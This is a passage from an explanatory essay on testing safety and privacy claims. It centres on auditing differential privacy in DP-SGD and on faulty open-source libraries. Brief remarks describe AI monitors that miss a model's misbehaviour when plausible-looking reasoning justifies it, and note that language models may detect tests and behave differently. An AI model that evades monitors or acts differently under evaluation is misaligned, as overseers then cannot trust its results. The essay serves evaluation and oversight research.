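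Listing defeaters in advance makes it easier to spot when someone explains away a bad result to save a claim. If a developer dismisses a bad result because of the scorer, others can check whether she listed the scorer as a concern beforehand, and whether she would also have dismissed a good result from it. However, a long list does not show how much each defeater matters, and people can leave it open indefinitely.

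Under Zhu and Chang's protocol, a case gets no score when an assumption fails. Their simulated system had 24 components at three levels of demand, which makes 72 cases. If the system rarely used a component, the records contained too little information to reveal a fault there. Zhu and Chang therefore decided in advance how much data a case needed, and left 17 of the 72 cases unscored. They left one more unscored because the later data were too sparse for a comparison. Counting these 18 cases as "no fault found" would have presented missing evidence as good performance. They also report separately whether the test ran correctly, how much it covered and how often it raised false alarms, so that a good result on one cannot hide a bad result on another.

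Zhu and Chang acknowledge that refusal may mean that failures affecting only a few users go unexamined, because the cases with too little data tend to be the rare ones. Their thresholds come from a single simulator, and they advise against using them elsewhere without new checks.

Under the protocol, a change in the system's circumstances is a reason to renew the reference data. In one experiment, a detector's reference data came from the middle level of demand. The detector raised no alarms in 15 batches at that level, but 29 in the 30 batches at the lower and higher levels, where conditions had changed. None of the 45 batches contained a planted fault. The alarms showed that the old reference data no longer applied, not that the system was faulty, so it would be misleading to report them as a 64% false alarm rate.

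Monitoring after release can reveal that some assumption was false even when nobody knows which one. Suppose a system has no failures in 3,000 test runs and then 40 in its first 10,000 runs after release. If the failure rate had been the same throughout and the runs were independent, the chance that all 40 failures would occur after release is about 1 in 37,000. The developer may be able to explain the difference, but until she does, she can't keep using the test result as evidence about deployment.

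Monitors also make mistakes. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Before treating an absence of alarms as evidence that a system is behaving well, a developer should find out how many known failures the monitor catches, including those with a plausible justification.

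## Proved guarantees put to the test: differential privacy

Testers need more runs than they can usually carry out to establish a very low failure rate, and they still have to assume that the test resembled deployment. A mathematical proof seems to avoid both problems because it covers every input its assumptions allow, including those too rare for any test to reach. Perhaps developers should therefore prove their claims instead of sampling.

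But a proof applies to the running system only as far as that system matches the mathematical model. The code may contain a mistake, or the proof may cover a slightly different algorithm from the one that runs. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned readers about some code, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022), a paper about this gap, quotes his warning at the start.

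Differential privacy is a probabilistic guarantee about training algorithms. It comes with a proof, and researchers routinely test whether real software satisfies it.

### What epsilon and delta limit

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records. If the training algorithm is differentially private, leaving out any one patient's record would hardly have changed the probability of any result. The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one person's record. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set A of possible outputs,

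P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ A) + δ.

The output is the trained model, and the probabilities come from random noise that the algorithm adds during training.

Epsilon (ε) limits the factor by which one record can change the probability of any result. The limit is 1.23 for ε = 0.21, 2.7 for ε = 1, and almost 3,000 for ε = 8. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 8 as a common value in practice, so a proved guarantee can still be weak.

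Delta (δ) is an extra probability on top of that factor. Developers usually set δ very low, for example at 1 in 100,000, but it still allows rare disasters. An algorithm that publishes the whole dataset 1 time in 100,000, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

Suppose a model trained without Anna's record would give out her address 1 time in a million. With ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, adding her record can raise the rate to at most about 11 times in a million. The guarantee covers only the effect of her own record, so the model may still give out her address if it appears in hundreds of other people's records.

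The usual algorithm for training a model privately is DP-SGD. Like an ordinary training algorithm, it takes a batch of examples at each step and calculates how each one would change the model's parameters. It then shrinks any change larger than a fixed limit (clipping), sums the changes, and adds random noise in proportion to that limit. The proof depends only on how much one record can affect the sum (the sensitivity), how much noise the algorithm adds, and how often it does so.

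### An audit, step by step

If the guarantee holds, nobody can reliably tell from a finished model whether a particular record was in the training data, so an auditor tests the guarantee by trying to do this.

1. She picks a dataset and one extra record. She trains many models with the record and many without it, using fresh noise each time.
2. She gives each finished model a score, such as its error on the extra record. If the error is below a threshold she chose beforehand, she guesses that the training data included the record.
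3. She counts how often she guessed "included" for the models trained with the record (true positives) and for those trained without it (false positives), and puts statistical limits on both rates.
4. She converts these limits into a lower bound on ε and compares it with the claimed value.

The conversion follows directly from the definition. Let A be the set of models for which she guesses "included". The true positive rate can then be at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. Rearranging gives

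ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) ÷ false positive rate).

She can't just insert the observed rates, because small counts are unreliable. If she guessed "included" only once and was right, the observed false positive rate would be 0 and the bound would be infinite. Auditors therefore use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. The upper limit is the rate at which a count no higher than the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%. The lower limit is the rate at which a count no lower than the observed one would have that probability. Both limits come from the exact binomial distribution, so they also work for small counts. When the count is zero, the upper limit is the zero-failure bound.

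To compute the bound on ε, the auditor uses the lower confidence limit for the true positive rate and the upper confidence limit for the false positive rate. Each limit is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so the bound is too high at most 5% of the time. Throughout the table, she guesses "included" for 10% of the models trained with the record and 1% of those trained without it.

| Models trained each way | True positives | False positives | True positive rate at least | False positive rate at most | ε at least |
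|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 8.2% | 1.8% | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 9.4% | 1.2% | 2.0 |

If the developer claims ε = 1, the audit with 100 models of each kind is inconclusive, and the two larger audits refute it. With even more models, the bound would approach ln(10), or about 2.3. To get a higher bound, the auditor would need a better way of guessing.

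She must also choose the threshold before seeing the results. Many auditors have tried several thresholds on the same models and reported the one that gave the highest bound. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, reanalysed earlier audits and found that this practice pushed the lower bound above the proved upper limit up to four times as often as the stated confidence level allows. Valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% smaller. The error had gone unnoticed because most audits are so weak that even an inflated bound stays below the proved limit. An auditor can avoid the error by choosing the threshold with a separate set of models, or by applying a Bonferroni correction for the number of thresholds she tries.

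### A published guarantee that failed

In 2022 another research group published a training method called Backpropagation Clipping and its code. They reported that it could train a model to recognise handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy while guaranteeing ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵. According to Tramèr and colleagues, this was 30 times better than the state of the art.

They audited the code with the same 60,000 training images plus one extra image with a wrong label and a small checkerboard pattern. A model trained on this extra image tends to have a lower error on the wrong label. To find a revealing image, they tried 25 candidates on 26,000 models in total, and used 2,000 more models to set the threshold. They then discarded all these models so that the choices could not bias the result.

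For the audit, they trained 100,000 models with the extra image and 100,000 without it. They guessed "included" for 4,922 of the first group (true positives) and 174 of the second (false positives). If the claim were true, 174 false positives would allow at most about 216 true positives. With over 99.9999999% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson limits were at least 4,491 true positives and at most 274 false positives per 100,000 models. These limits give a lower bound of 2.79 for ε, more than ten times the claimed value.

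Tramèr and colleagues say that a smaller audit of 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence, and would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor. The 1,000 models don't include the 28,000 they used to choose the image and the threshold, though a luckier or more experienced auditor might have needed fewer for that step.

The cause was a coding mistake. The program averaged the error over each batch of 4,096 images, which divided each image's contribution by 4,096 before the clipping step. It then clipped these contributions at the full limit but calculated the noise as if the limit had also been divided by 4,096, so it added only 1/4,096 of the noise required. The method's developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which makes the model much less useful.

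Ordinary tests would not have revealed this mistake, because too little noise makes a model more accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier privacy programs with very similar errors.

### Twelve libraries

An audit of this kind requires many training runs and doesn't show where the fault is. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, developed a check that takes less computation and examines the program's intermediate values. They run the program on one dataset and record what each noise-adding step returns. Then they run it again on a dataset that differs by one record, with the same random seed, and force the noise-adding steps to return the recorded values. In a correct program, private data affect the rest of the calculation only through these noisy values, so any difference in the rest of the calculation between the two runs is a leak. The check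 also compares the inputs to each noise-adding step across the two runs. If they differ by more than the declared sensitivity, the program adds too little noise.

This check can expose a fault with a single pair of runs and no statistics. When Cebere and colleagues do not trust a noise-adding step in a program, they run that step many times and estimate its privacy loss separately.

They examined 12 open-source libraries and report 13 privacy violations. They describe faults in eight libraries.

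| Library | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| SmartNoise Synth | Sets the noise for cleaned data but uses the uncleaned data |
| SmartNoise SQL | Uses 1/δ where the formula requires its logarithm |
| Diffprivlib | Ignores the upper limit of a variable when setting the noise |
| Private-PGM | Underestimates how much one record can change a score |
| Synthcity | Can set the noise to zero |
| MOSTLY AI | Runs two noisy steps but counts the privacy cost of only one |
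| dpmm | Reads the range of possible values directly from the private data |
| Opacus | Uses the exact number of records, which the guarantee treats as private |

The fault in SmartNoise SQL makes the program overstate the privacy loss, so it does not break the guarantee. The other seven libraries had faults that can weaken privacy. In Private-PGM, programmers seem to have introduced the fault when they moved the algorithm to a new package, since the original research code had the correct value.

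Cebere and colleagues stopped examining each algorithm once they found one fault, so the true number of faults may be higher. They found none in JAX-Privacy, Google Differential Privacy, PipelineDP and OpenDP, but they tested only some of the algorithms in these libraries, on a limited selection of datasets. They point out that passing an audit does not prove a program is correct.

### A proof about a different algorithm

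The code in these libraries did not match the mathematics, but a proof can also analyse a different algorithm from the one used in practice. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that many published proofs analyse DP-SGD as if it released the noisy sum of the changes to the model. In practice, many versions first divide this sum by the batch size or by the expected batch size, which depends on the number of records in the dataset.

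Dividing by the expected batch size rescales the noise, so if the dataset grows from four records to five, the spread of the noise falls by a fifth. A model with a million parameters contains a million samples of that noise, so an observer can measure its spread very accurately and work out how many records the dataset had.

Wang and colleagues audited a single training step of four published methods, using datasets of four and five images. All four leaked more than their proofs allowed. Tests this thorough take too much computation for large datasets, so the team calculated limits instead for a dataset of 60,000 images. Three of the four guarantees were still noticeably weaker than claimed. Earlier audits had missed the problem because they tested the version without the division.

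How serious this is depends on which facts are meant to be private. If the number of records is public, developers can use a version of differential privacy that compares datasets of equal size, and dividing by the expected batch size then reveals nothing private. Cebere and colleagues found that libraries often don't specify which version they use, and they recommend that the software require users to choose one.

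Developers can make a program more likely to match its proof by building it only from components with proved properties, as OpenDP does. They can also write the whole program in a language that checks privacy automatically, but Cebere and colleagues report that few do, because it usually means learning an unfamiliar language and rewriting existing software. A company can use cryptography to prove that it ran the algorithm it described, but this would not have helped with the division problem, where the proof was about the wrong algorithm.

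### When an audit finds no violation

As Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) explain in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, a proof gives an upper bound on ε and an audit gives a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the claimed value, either the claim is false or the auditor was unlucky, and the auditor can limit the probability of bad luck. A lower bound below the claimed value doesn't show that the claim is true, because the auditor may have picked an uninformative record, guessed badly or trained too few models. Tramèr and colleagues say that even if the image they chose for their own audit had revealed nothing, this would not have confirmed the guarantee, which covers every possible record.

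The weakness of an audit matters most when training is expensive. Nobody will train a large language model a thousand times to check a privacy claim, so Steinke and colleagues devised an audit that needs only one training run. The auditor prepares many extra records and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training, she guesses the result of each toss, and may skip the ones she is unsure about. If δ is 0, each guess is right with a probability of at most

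e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε),

which is 73% for ε = 1. The guesses are not independent, because they all concern the same model, but Steinke and colleagues prove that the number of correct guesses is no more likely to be high than if they were. If the auditor gets 85 of 100 guesses right, she can reject ε = 1, because so many correct guesses would have a probability of less than 1%.

They tried this on an image classifier with a proved ε of 4 and obtained a lower bound of 1.8. The gap probably reflects the limits of the single-run audit rather than privacy beyond the proved guarantee, because earlier audits with many training runs had shown that the standard analysis of DP-SGD is tight for the strongest attackers.

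*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2026) identifies three reasons for such gaps and illustrates each with an algorithm that has no finite ε, but that a single-run audit can hardly distinguish from a perfectly private one.

- **Only a few records suffer.** An algorithm publishes one randomly chosen record. The auditor learns nothing about the others, so most of her guesses are no better than coin tosses.
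- **The leak is rare.** An algorithm usually publishes nothing but occasionally publishes everything. A single run will probably miss the leak.
- **The records hide one another.** An algorithm publishes only whether the number of included records is odd or even. Someone who knew about all the records but one could work out the last, but the auditor has to guess them all at once.

In principle, an audit with many runs avoids these problems, because its lower bound approaches the true ε for every algorithm, given the best choice of datasets and enough runs. In Keinan and colleagues' single-run experiments with DP-SGD at ε = 2, the average lower bound was only 0.49 when each extra record affected a different parameter. It rose to 0.62 when eight records shared each parameter, because the auditor had more records to choose her guesses from. Adding more records eventually made the bound worse,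 because they made one another harder to detect.

Xiang and colleagues show that part of the gap comes from the statistics. Steinke and colleagues' method describes an algorithm's privacy by a single pair of numbers, ε and δ. Xiang and colleagues, like some earlier researchers, use the whole curve of the lowest false negative rate an attacker can achieve at each false positive rate. Unlike those researchers, they also account for the auditor reporting only her most confident guesses. If she reports one guess out of a vast number, it should almost certainly be right, so a correct guess is weak evidence of a leak.

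With these changes, a single run recovered nearly the full ε of some simple algorithms that add noise to each secret separately. This agrees with a proof by Keinan and colleagues that single-run audits can be tight for any algorithm that processes each record by itself. For DP-SGD, which mixes the records, Xiang and colleagues obtained higher bounds than earlier methods did, but did not show that they were tight. A regulator who receives a single-run bound of 0.5 for a model with a claimed ε of 2 should therefore not treat 0.5 as an estimate of the true ε.

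### Why privacy claims are easier to refute

A differential privacy claim covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, so an auditor can test it with the most revealing record she can construct, such as a mislabelled image of a digit with a checkerboard in the corner. The developer can't object that the record is unrealistic. By contrast, the claim that a model fails "at most 1 time in 1,000" applies only to a particular sampling frame, so a developer can dismiss a red-teamer's worst prompt as unrepresentative.

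The auditor also knows whether each model's training data included the record, so she can score her guesses without error. Testers of model behaviour usually depend on a human or automated judge, whose mistakes can outnumber the real failures. DP-SGD also processes the auditor's record like any other, whereas a language model may detect a test and behave differently.

Another advantage is that the auditor does not have to wait for a model to reveal someone's private data. A slightly lower error on one image, in about 5% of the models trained with that image, was enough to expose the fault in the digit recogniser. This advantage does not extend to δ. To show by testing alone that an algorithm publishes its whole dataset at most 1 time in 100,000, an auditor would need about 300,000 training runs in which this never happened.

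Most claims about model behaviour have a numerical limit at best, and lack the other features. Developers could add one of them by claiming that no request of a certain kind succeeds in more than 1 run in 1,000, instead of giving an average success rate over many requests. A tester could then repeatedly run the worst request she can find. Such a claim is much harder to satisfy, because a model that refuses nearly every harmful request may still comply with one of them almost every time, as GPT-4o mini probably did in the tests by Kher and colleagues.
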